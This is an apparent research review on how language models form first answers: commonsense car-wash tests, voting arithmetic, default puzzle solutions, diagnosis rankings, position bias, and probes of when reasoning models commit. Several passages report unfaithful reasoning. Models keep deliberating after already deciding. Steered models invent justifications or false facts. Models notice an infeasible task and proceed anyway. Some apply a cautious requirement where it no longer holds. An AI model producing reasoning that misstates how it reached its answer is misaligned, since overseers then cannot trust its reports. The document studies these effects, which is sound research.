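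A correct answer to such a question is still hard to interpret. A model may recommend driving because it takes into account that the car must be there, or because it favours the more cautious option whenever a question looks like this one. To distinguish these explanations, Li and colleagues built a second set of 100 scenarios, each in two nearly identical versions. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object easy to carry instead of too heavy, which changes the best action. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the best action in each version.

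Let $p_A$ be the probability that a model chooses the cautious option when the requirement applies, and $p_R$ the probability that it chooses the same option when the edit has removed the requirement. The model's selectivity is

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always takes the cautious option would get a perfect score on an ordinary test, where the requirement always applies, but its selectivity would be zero.

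| | Cautious option when needed | Cautious option when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models in this test acted on a requirement that had been removed more often than they missed one that was present. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually acted on one that was no longer there. We would expect this too if a question's appearance partly determines the answer, though here the appearance suggests a catch. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the scenarios.

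The pairs also showed that added instructions rarely made the models more selective. Li and colleagues tested three additions to the prompt on four models, asking them to think step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations reliably increased selectivity, and the gain was small (0.04, for DeepSeek R1 with the goal broken into steps). Another prompt, which asked the models to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, because the model began to act as if the requirement applied everywhere.

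Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built a harder test from 1,145 everyday tasks that cannot work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each task includes numbers that suggest a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. The more numbers a task contained, the worse the models did. Wu and colleagues selected tasks that a strong model had got wrong, so these rates do not measure how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

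The models often noticed that something was wrong. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but went ahead anyway in 44% of the tasks, and declined in only 27%. By contrast, the captain who pulled his crew out of the overheated house acted on a mismatch he could not explain.

Wu and colleagues took cases of this kind from four models and asked the models about the physical facts alone, without the surrounding task. The models gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but the framing of the task suppresses it. The choice of cases almost guarantees that conclusion, since the models had already shown that they saw the problem. The result is weaker evidence about cases in which the models never mentioned the problem.

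Wu and colleagues also report that a short instruction to check first whether a task is feasible improved results considerably. But their test contains no matching feasible tasks, so a model that became more likely to call any task infeasible would also improve.

### Is the question ambiguous?

A defender of the models could object that the question about walking or driving to the car wash is misleading. People rarely ask whether to walk or drive unless both are possible, and they leave out what seems obvious. A cooperative listener might suppose that the car is already there, or that the speaker wants to look at the place first.

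There is some evidence that the car wash question is flawed. Opper had 10,000 people answer it, and 28.5% chose walking. Only seven of the 53 models did better than these people. Li and colleagues also considered a car wash scenario for their 100 pairs, but it failed validation by human raters even after a rewrite. The raters may have disagreed about the original version or only about the altered one, or may have found the wording unnatural. The flat tyre question is more clearly flawed. Li and colleagues count driving as correct, yet their paper also gives driving on a flat tyre as an example of a plan that cannot work.

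However, the human answers do not establish whether the question is ambiguous. People who tap one of two buttons in a hurry may make the same mistake as the models without finding the question ambiguous.

Three other results count against ambiguity as the main explanation. When Jo stated that the car was in the driveway, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed to recommend driving in 14 of 20 runs, and Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 37 of 40 sampled runs. In the distance experiment, where only the distance in the question changes, models that recommend walking at 100 metres recommend driving at several kilometres. Recommending driving makes sense only if the car is with the user.

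The failure also appears in scenarios where the human raters agreed. In one, the choice is whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car. The ten models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Ambiguity may well inflate the error rate on the original question, but it cannot explain results like this one.

### Newer models

By July 2026 the strongest models had largely stopped missing this kind of requirement when they chose between two labelled options. In the 16 paired scenarios where something had to be at the destination, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96% of the time, but GPT-5.4 was right only 47% of the time. In the larger set of prompts, where models answered in their own words, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 81% of such cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. All these models have since had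 successors, so the figures are weak evidence about the best models at the end of the year.

Opper has continued to poll models on the original question, but its polls are undated. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, which covered 35 models, 22 recommended walking, including GPT-5.4 Mini, and 12 recommended driving. Opper's *I want to wash my car* records a single answer from Claude Opus 4.8, which recommended driving and gave the right reason.

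A right answer to the original question is now weaker evidence than it was in February, because "drive" has become the familiar answer for a model that has come across the riddle. Perplexity's Sonar Pro was right in only four of ten runs in Opper's first test. In another Opper poll, it recommended taking the car, and its response cited sources and described the "AI car wash test" as one that catches models that fixate on distance. A better test would be to ask a model how to get to the same car wash to buy a gift card.

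## What counts as a model's first candidate

In the chess experiments, a player's first option was the first move the player mentioned or wrote down. With a language model, "first" can mean at least four things, and a finding about one of them may not hold for the others.

### Four meanings of "first"

The fire captain example illustrates all four. In it, the invented model advised the captain either to send hoses to one of three floors or to evacuate the building.

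- The most probable opening token is "Send", although the most common answer is to evacuate the building.
- The first complete response is whatever the model writes the first time someone runs it. With sampling this is a matter of chance, so it could be the evacuation or any of the hose answers.
- The first candidate answer in a reasoning trace can differ from the final one. A trace might begin by proposing hoses for the second floor and still end with an evacuation.
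- The first item in a list is what the model writes at the top when someone asks for several options. By the time it writes the second item, the first is part of its input.

*Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes earlier research on multiple-choice questions in which a model's most probable first token sometimes differed from the answer it wrote out. When they differed, the written answer was less likely than the first-token answer to change if researchers reordered the options.

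A reasoning trace makes token probabilities even harder to interpret. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, ran the small model Qwen2.5-7B 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions and compared the probability of the answer letter it wrote with that of the next most probable letter. Even when a run's answer differed from the model's most common answer to that question, the letter it wrote was typically about 700 million times as probable as the next. The letter was almost certain given the reasoning in that run, but another run could end in a different letter that was also almost certain given its own reasoning.

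When a model is told to answer spontaneously, its reply is still an ordinary sample from a different prompt, not a more immediate response. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, asked GPT-4 for the first number that came to mind on topics such as daily hours of television, and also for the average and the ideal. In 24 of 36 topics, the first number lay on the ideal side of the average, which they interpret as a pull towards ideal values.

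But in 25 of the 36 topics the quick number averaged between 2 and 4, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day. The ideal was usually below the average, so a habit of giving small numbers could explain much of this result. A second experiment, which gave the model a hundred values for an invented hobby, avoided this problem and also showed a shift towards the ideal.

### Why the first run is no better than the tenth

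Suppose someone puts the same question to a model ten times, each time in a new conversation with the same settings. Every response comes from the same probability distribution. If $Q_k$ is the quality of the $k$-th response, then

$$E[Q_1] = E[Q_2] = \dots = E[Q_{10}]$$

The order of responses from ten separate runs is random, so the first is no better on average than the tenth and, if there are no ties, has a one in ten chance of being the best. Coming first is therefore no reason to choose a response. The chess masters' first moves, by contrast, were better than their second and third.

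We can't infer from this how good the first response is. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, its first and tenth answers are each 95% likely to be correct.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) treats a model's product ideas as random draws from a distribution of quality. The quality of the best idea then depends on how many ideas the model produces, how good they are on average and how much they vary. For example, if scores were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the first idea would average 50 and the best of ten would average about 91, though someone would still have to recognise which idea was best.

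### One draw or five

When answers are easy to compare, a common alternative to judging their quality is to take a vote. Researchers call this self-consistency. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. A single draw produces the leading answer with probability 0.6. The probability that it wins a majority of five draws is

$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4 + 0.6^5 \approx 0.683$$

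Voting makes the leading answer more likely to win, whether or not it is right:

| Number of draws | Accuracy if the leading answer is right | Accuracy if the leading answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% |

On hard questions the leading answer is often wrong. In Bahuguna's study, a vote among 64 responses was less accurate than a single response on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, though these figures include questions where accuracy fell only slightly. Average accuracy still rose slightly with voting, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 percentage points, which outweighed the losses on many others.

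The leading answer was often wrong even when the responses agreed strongly. On the questions with the most agreement, it was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, where guessing would score about 25%. Qwen and Llama are small models here, without special training in reasoning, and stronger models may do better.

With more than two possible answers, the winner may also have few votes. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) examined votes among five responses from each of two small models. The five responses contained 3.8 different answers on average for one model and 3.0 for the other. In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two votes.

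*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) likewise found that voting helped on easy questions and made no difference or did harm on hard ones. But the study defined difficulty by how often the model answered correctly, so most of this pattern follows from the arithmetic above.

Disagreement among a model's responses is also ambiguous, because a question can have several correct answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give the example of asking a model to name an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 20 responses, 6 name acetaminophen, 12 name ibuprofen and 2 are wrong. Acetaminophen has 30% support, although 90% of the responses are correct. In their tests of Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one correct answer to 61.7% on questions with six, while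 the usual measure of agreement fell from 51.3% to 35.9%.

### One default among several right answers

When a problem has several equally good solutions, quality can't explain why a model gives one rather than another. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) used such problems to study defaults in six open-weight models. In 72 symbolic puzzles, the model had to assign five items to five positions under a list of exclusions that left two, four or six solutions. Another 48 were logic puzzles about people in houses, with enough clues removed to leave two to four solutions. Hou and Tang told the models that any valid solution was acceptable and gave each model each puzzle 32 times.

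All six models strongly favoured one solution. If a model had chosen at random among six solutions, the most frequent one would have made up about 26% of its valid answers, which is more than one in six because chance alone makes some solutions more frequent than others. The actual share was 28 to 47 percentage points higher. On the logic puzzles, the most frequent solution exceeded its expected share by 24 to 42 points.

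Different models also tended to have the same default. Across the 15 pairs of models, the defaults matched on 63% to 91% of the symbolic puzzles, compared with about 30% by chance, and on 66% to 95% of the logic puzzles, compared with about 39% by chance. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models agreed most, but the two Qwen models agreed least on the symbolic puzzles, so sharing a developer does not explain the overlap.

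Models that share defaults can still be told apart. *Forty Questions* (2026) shows that one-word answers to prompts such as "bird", "dessert" and "philosopher" can reveal which of 94 models produced them. One well-chosen question identified the model 11% to 15% of the time, and 25 questions did so 96% to 98% of the time. These prompts have no puzzle structure to push the models towards the same answer, which may partly explain why their answers differ.

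Models could still produce the solutions they rarely gave. Hou and Tang added facts that ruled out every solution but one, and asked again. On the symbolic puzzles with six solutions, the three models they studied most closely gave some solutions only 4% to 10% of the time without the added facts. With them, the models produced the one remaining solution 95% to 100% of the time, however rarely they had given it before.

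Extra facts also make a puzzle easier, so this result alone does not show that a model could have found the rare solution without help. Two other results do show this. Models gave other solutions when the puzzle listed its values in a different order, with no facts added. When the researchers asked four of the models for a different solution, the first two answers together covered 56% to 75% of the possible solutions on average.

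### An ordered search

To find out what makes one solution the default, Hou and Tang compared the models' answers with those of simple search procedures. Each procedure fills in one item at a time, backs up when it gets stuck, and stops at the first complete solution, so the solution it finds depends on the order in which it takes the items.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara must each give a talk on a different day from Monday to Wednesday, and Cara is not free on Wednesday. A search in name order gives Ann Monday and tries Ben on Tuesday. That leaves only Wednesday for Cara, so the search moves Ben to Wednesday and gives Cara Tuesday. A search that starts with the person who has the fewest possible days finds another valid schedule, with Cara on Monday, Ann on Tuesday and Ben on Wednesday.

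On the symbolic puzzles, the models' answers fitted the fewest-options-first search better than the name-order search. Hou and Tang fixed the fewest-options-first predictions in advance for 48 new puzzles, each presented in four ways. Where the two searches predicted different solutions, fewest-options-first matched more of every model's answers than name order did, by 26 to 45 percentage points. It also predicted the most frequent valid answer in 63% to 69% of all presentations, compared with about 21% for a random guess.

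When the researchers reversed the order in which the logic puzzles listed their values, the models gave the newly predicted solution 30 to 52 percentage points more often. Telling the models which search order to follow also made the predicted solution more common. Asking them to choose at random had almost no effect on their answers to the symbolic puzzles, presumably because it didn't change the search order.

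Hou and Tang caution that the search describes which answers the models give, not how they compute them. When they fitted a mixture of eight search procedures to the answers of five models, the procedures accounted for 52% to 80% of the mixture, and the rest looked like random choice.

The relevant order also varies by task. Five of the six models tended to choose the earliest available time when scheduling meetings. For trips between cities, starting with the city that had the fewest possible positions in the itinerary did not predict the models' default.

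A dominant answer need not come from recognition, which is the main lesson for the comparison with fire commanders. The models Hou and Tang studied normally wrote out their reasoning. When they made four of the models answer without it, the share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 points. They also limited these answers to 48 tokens and supplied the opening words, so the missing reasoning may not account for the whole drop. The result still suggests that these defaults mostly came from working through the puzzle in a similar way each time. By contrast, the immediate preference for walking to the car wash arose without any written reasoning.

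### Is the first item on a list the best?

A list is the closest counterpart to the chess experiments, because the model produces its options one after another. However, earlier items in a list influence later ones. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a list of fitness products in which an early idea about progress tracking leads to later ideas on the same theme. Hou and Tang measured a similar effect in Olmo-3.1-32B. When an earlier answer remained in the conversation, its share of the new answers rose by 15 to 33 percentage points.

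Medical diagnosis offers the most evidence on whether the first item is the best. Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, gave GPT-4o descriptions of 4,917 patients with rare diseases and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. With English prompts, it put the right diagnosis first in 978 cases, second or third in 350, and lower on the list in 204.

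*Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* covers ten-item lists from three older models. *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks*, a review of oral and maxillofacial pathology, includes a study by Tomo and colleagues that compared ChatGPT-4 with specialists. The last column of the table shows how often the right diagnosis came first when the list included it.

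| | Right diagnosis on the list | Right diagnosis first | First when on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, rare diseases | 31.2% | 19.9% | 64% |
| GPT-4, case reports | 86.7% | 54.6% | 63% |
| Bard, case reports | 68.6% | 31.4% | 46% |
| LLaMA2, case reports | 54.6% | 23.0% | 42% |
| ChatGPT-4, oral pathology | 80.2% | 61.8% | 77% |
| Specialists, oral pathology | 86.6% | 82.3% | 95% |

If a ten-item list were in random order, a right diagnosis on it would come first 10% of the time. The models did much better than that, so they tend to list better diagnoses first, whereas separate runs have no such order. The specialists included the right diagnosis only slightly more often than ChatGPT-4 but were much more likely to put it first. If the specialists wrote shorter lists, that could explain part of this gap.

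However, a ranked list doesn't show which option the model would have produced first without being asked to rank. Chimirri and colleagues asked for an ordered list. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, told their models to put the primary diagnosis first and let them reason before answering, so the models could sort their candidates before writing the list. GPT-5.1's first diagnosis was right for 59.2% of 184 emergency intensive care patients, and the best model reached 64.1%.

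There is less evidence on lists that the model wasn't asked to rank. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that when models wrote multiple-choice questions without option labels such as A and B, the odds that the correct answer came first were 76% higher than with labels. This could mean that models produce good options earlier, but they might just have a habit of writing the answer before inventing the wrong alternatives.

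Hou and Tang also asked the three main models to list every solution. In 70% to 80% of the lists, the first solution was the one that the fewest-options-first search reaches first. This suggests some order, but not one based on quality, because all the solutions were equally good.

In another task, the first items were the worst. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) describes an experiment in which two small models had to continue a sequence of 64 random numbers. The true average ranged from −50 to 50 across conditions, but the models' first numbers were biased towards about −30. Later numbers settled close to the true average. The task is very different from expert decision making, but it shows that a model's output can improve as a list goes on.

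None of these studies exactly repeats the chess design. That would mean asking a model for several options without telling it to rank them, having experts rate each one, and checking whether the ratings fall from the first option to the last.

### The first option in the prompt

When a prompt lists options, many models favour particular positions in the list. People sometimes call this a preference for the first option, but it does not show which option the model would have come up with first, because the user set the order.

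According to Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia asked GPT and Llama models which of two sets of items was more similar to a third. The models chose the set that came first in the prompt 63% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. Telling them that order did not matter made no significant difference. Averaging over prompts with different orders, labels and wording almost eliminated the bias.

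The bias does not always favour the first position. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) examined models' choices between résumés and between colours, and found that models favoured the first option when all the options were good and later ones when the options were worse. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested three systems that choose from a list, moving the correct tool from first to tenth place. Accuracy fell from 80% to 67% for GPT-6 Luna Decisions but rose slightly for the other two, Jev and Liquid d1.

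The order of the options barely affects some recent models. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) describes a test in which models chose which of two qualities a future update should improve. GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemma4-31B made nearly the same choices in either order, while Claude-Sonnet-5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed their choice with the order on nearly half of the pairs that counted as decisive.

A test can also show no bias because its questions were too easy. *Bits or permutations?* describes a study of four models in which position had a detectable effect only when accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models were right so often that order could make little difference.

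Order within a single description is a separate issue. In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) gave three models pairs of job candidates described by the same six adjectives in different orders. ChatGPT chose the candidate with the positive adjectives first 65.5% of the time, Gemini showed no preference, and Claude refused to choose. When the models rated each candidate separately, any preference they showed favored the one with the negative adjectives first.

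The defaults Hou and Tang found also depend on the prompt, since the models tended to try values in the order the puzzle listed them. But the prompt listed parts of a solution, not complete solutions to choose from. Reversing the order in which the symbolic puzzles introduced the values shifted the answers by 38 to 42 points, while reversing the order of the exclusions shifted them by only 4 to 7. A search that tries values in order and has to check every exclusion anyway would explain that difference, whereas a general preference for whatever comes first in the text would not.

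## When a model settles on an answer and whether it then tests it

If a language model tests its answers, the test can affect the result only if it comes before the model commits to an answer. Researchers have therefore looked for the point of commitment in reasoning traces, and have measured whether the text a model writes after its first candidate answer improves the result.

### Cutting a trace short

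The most direct way to find when a model settles on an answer is to interrupt its reasoning. Researchers take a finished trace, keep only its first few sentences, close the reasoning, and add an opening such as "Therefore, the final answer is" for the model to complete. Repeating this after every sentence of the trace shows what the model would have answered if it had stopped there.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this with three open-weight reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. The problems came from mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. After each cut they recorded the forced answer and the model's confidence $p_i$, which is the probability of its top choice after $i$ sentences. They then set a threshold halfway between the confidence with no reasoning, $p_0$, and the confidence with the full trace of $n$ sentences,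 $p_n$:

$$\tau = p_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_n - p_0)$$

The model counted as having a guess only above the threshold. That guess was either its final answer or an intermediate one that it later gave up.

Confidence rarely built up gradually. In gpt-oss-20b's mathematics traces it was mostly near $p_0$ or near $p_n$, with little in between, and the largest rise from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary:

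$$i^* = \underset{1 \le i \le n}{\arg\max}\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

After this sentence, confidence stayed above the threshold in every trace they analysed.

The point at which the answer settled depended mainly on the model. Gemma often settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the set of problems, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Gemma therefore often wrote around four fifths of its reasoning after settling.

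An abrupt change does not by itself indicate recognition. In a mathematics problem, the boundary may be the sentence where the model finishes the calculation. Scalena and colleagues also kept only traces in which reasoning improved the output. They dropped those where the model was right without reasoning and those where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. An immediate answer would have been good enough in many of the dropped cases, so the study cannot show how often a model has its answer from the start.

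### Wrong numbers before and after the boundary

If the answer depends on the text before the boundary, errors there should do more damage than errors after it. Scalena and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. They changed a share of the numbers by up to five in either direction and forced the model to answer again. In one condition, they cut the trace at the boundary and changed numbers in the part before it. In the other, they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary.

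| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, errors before the boundary | Same answer, errors after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The gap is large, but the comparison is uneven. The model still had an intact copy of the reasoning that produced its answer when the errors came after the boundary, but not when they came before it.

The last figure in the table also shows that later text can matter. When half of the later numbers were wrong, the answer changed in 28% of runs. In an ordinary trace, later text may have little effect mainly because it agrees with the earlier text.

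Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. Much of it reads like doubts about the result or plans for another check. They caution that this text may still be useful in ways a forced answer cannot reveal, such as helping with follow-up questions.

### Guesses that the model gives up

Many of gpt-oss-20b's mathematics traces went straight from no guess to the final answer. A good proportion contained at least one intermediate guess, to which the model gave an average probability of 0.69. Traces with an intermediate guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without.

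This looks like what the lieutenant did at the road sign, when he considered and rejected three ways of securing the woman before ordering the belt. But a model that has to answer mid-calculation might just give its latest intermediate result. Different traces for the same problem tended to contain the same guesses at similar points, as we would expect if the guesses were steps in a standard calculation. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to check the trace for whether the model considers each guess as an answer and rejects it.

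A simpler experiment tracked the model's preference token by token. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and told it to write five lines with the verdict last. At each token $t$ before the verdict they computed

$$\delta_t = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

from the model's own probabilities for the two verdicts. They counted the model as committed from the first token at which $\delta_t$ favoured the eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of about 88%) and never switched afterwards.

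On average, the model settled on its answer 17 to 31 tokens before stating it, in responses where the answer came after roughly 37 to 54 tokens. Settling early is not a sign that the answer is right, because in eight runs of a task that compared two sums, the model settled on the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before stating it.

### Easy and hard questions

To find out how often a model has its answer from the beginning, researchers need to include questions that it could answer without reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues did so in *Reasoning Theater* (2026) with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They tried to predict each model's final answer from an unfinished reasoning trace by forcing the model to answer, by training a probe on the activations so far, and by asking a second language model to read the text and say whether it had reached an answer. The probe had to combine activations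 from many tokens, because simple probes that read one token did little better than chance.

MMLU-Redux is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test of difficult graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were both accurate from the start, long before the second model could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from start to finish.

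One of these questions asked what people meant by "New World Order". DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe had predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence since the first step. On a question about Python 3, by contrast, the probe predicted an answer that would have been right for Python 2 until step 38, when the model noted the difference between the versions. The probe's prediction and the text then both changed to a new answer.

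This is the closest match so far to Klein's account. On familiar material the model has an answer almost at once, and on unfamiliar material it has to work towards one. Among the DeepSeek-R1 models, the largest also had a readable answer much earlier than the smallest, which Boppana and colleagues attribute to greater stored knowledge. But a commander who recognises a fire acts, whereas the model keeps writing as if it had not decided.

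Some of the hesitation in these traces is genuine. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations appeared about twice as often per step in the DeepSeek-R1 traces where the probe was less confident. But Boppana and colleagues found that these moments sometimes came before a change in the probe's reading and sometimes after it.

These results seem to conflict with Scalena and colleagues' finding that the position of the boundary depended more on the model than on task difficulty. This may be because their traces excluded questions that a model could answer correctly straight away.

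### Answers readable before any reasoning

Some studies probe a model's activations before it writes the first word of its reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small models from the older Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, none trained as reasoning models. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activations at the colon.

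They scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. A useless probe gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The results followed the usefulness of reasoning on each task:

| Task | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.99 to 1.00 |
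| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.69 to 0.88 |

Reasoning raised the larger Gemma model's accuracy from 65% to 90% on the logic task but barely changed it on the anachronism task. So the model's upcoming answer was hardest to read on the task where it needed to reason.

Cox and colleagues also altered the models' reasoning. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed the answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with misleading reasoning had more effect, and on the anachronisms task it changed more than half of every model's answers. An answer can therefore be present before the reasoning and still change when the reasoning is altered.

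Cox and colleagues tested whether the probe had found something that influences the answer by steering the models, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations. This changed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Some models then invented facts to fit the new answer, and one stated that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. However, the steering was applied at every token of the response, including the final answer, so it may have changed that answer directly instead of changing an earlier decision. In a reasoning model, the probe had some success, but steering rarely changed the answer.

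Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success with reasoning models, on a narrower decision. *Therefore I am. I Think* examines whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool, such as a function that looks up the weather, or respond without one. Before the first reasoning token, a probe predicted this choice with an AUC above 0.90 on both models and both sets of requests. The probe's accuracy dropped early in the reasoning but was almost perfect by the end. Its prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

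Steering at the highest strength changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and which way steering pushed the decision. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it could not play songs. With steering, it noted the mismatch in its reasoning but then concluded that it should set the volume to 100. When steering produced a tool call, the model often invented a justification like this in its reasoning.

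Whether a model will call a tool may be unusually easy to predict in advance, because it depends largely on whether one of the listed tools fits the request, which the model can compute while it processes the prompt. The probe might be detecting that fit rather than a decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered along this direction throughout the response, so their experiment shows that the direction influences the choice but not that the choice was final before the reasoning began.

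### A decision or the next word

A probe that recovers an answer in the middle of a trace might only be detecting a name the model is about to write. Just before the model writes that name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. If the name happens to be the final answer, the probe will seem to have found an early decision.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the two possibilities in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several named candidates and let it write out its reasoning. In the runs where the model answered correctly, they found the point just before it first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one. They then trained one probe to predict the next candidate the model would mention and another to predict its final answer.

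The probe for the next mention was right 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%), but the probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%). Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. When Han and colleagues instead probed closer to the point where Qwen's conclusion named the answer, accuracy rose from 18% sixteen tokens before that point to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

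Han and colleagues' own follow-up limits this criticism. With Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on MMLU questions, a probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while a probe for the next option the model would mention beat its baseline by only 23. Even before the trace had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe was 40 points above its baseline. On questions the model got wrong, this probe usually gave the model's wrong answer and rarely the correct one. The model, the task, the positions and the type of probe had all changed since the first experiment, so Han and colleagues cannot say why the result reversed.

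The criticism applies most clearly to readings taken close to the answer, including those Jo took just before the car wash recommendation. It applies less to probes placed before the reasoning, where the answer is not the next word. It doesn't apply to the forced answers, which need no probe, but interrupting the model may push it to commit when it would otherwise have kept deliberating.

There is good evidence that models answering recall questions often have a likely answer early, but weaker evidence that this answer is already settled, since misleading reasoning can overturn it.

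### What happens after the first candidate

A model usually keeps reasoning after it finds a candidate answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this later reasoning in eight reasoning models, using 3,427 traces from each on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to mark every place where a trace reached a complete answer. People checked 426 of these marks and judged 94% of them correct.

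Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections didn't change the answer in substance. The candidates before and after were either both right or the same wrong answer. In most cases, less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one.

Models generated between 16.8% and 47.8% of their tokens after their first candidate answer, and these tokens raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Because such gains are small, several of the studies propose stopping early to save time.

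The 90% figure includes cases where the first candidate was right and the model correctly confirmed it, so it is not the rate at which models overlooked errors. If a model's first candidate is right 80% of the time, its accuracy can rise by at most 20 points, so a gain of 2 points would be a tenth of the possible improvement.

In *First Try Matters*, the first candidate answer typically came late, although the title might also suggest that these models do well by trusting a first impression. Between 52% and 83% of a model's tokens preceded the first candidate, and it came later on harder problems. Before then, the model could try different methods, notice mistakes and abandon lines of work. The study would not count any of this as reflection, because no complete answer had appeared yet. A first candidate of this kind is less like the lieutenant's first thought than the belt he ended up choosing.

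A training experiment in the same study supports this. Kang and colleagues trained two models on traces cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text constant. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher when the traces were cut at the sixth candidate than when they were cut at the first. Better first candidates accounted for 3.75 of those points, and better corrections for only 0.3.

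### Repairs and losses

Checking an answer can also do harm. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong answers that a check repairs, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

$$(1-a)\,r - a\,s$$

so checking helps only if

$$\frac{r}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

A check has to be more reliable when more of the first answers are right. If 80% are right, the check improves accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. If 95% are right, it must do so at more than nineteen times the rate.

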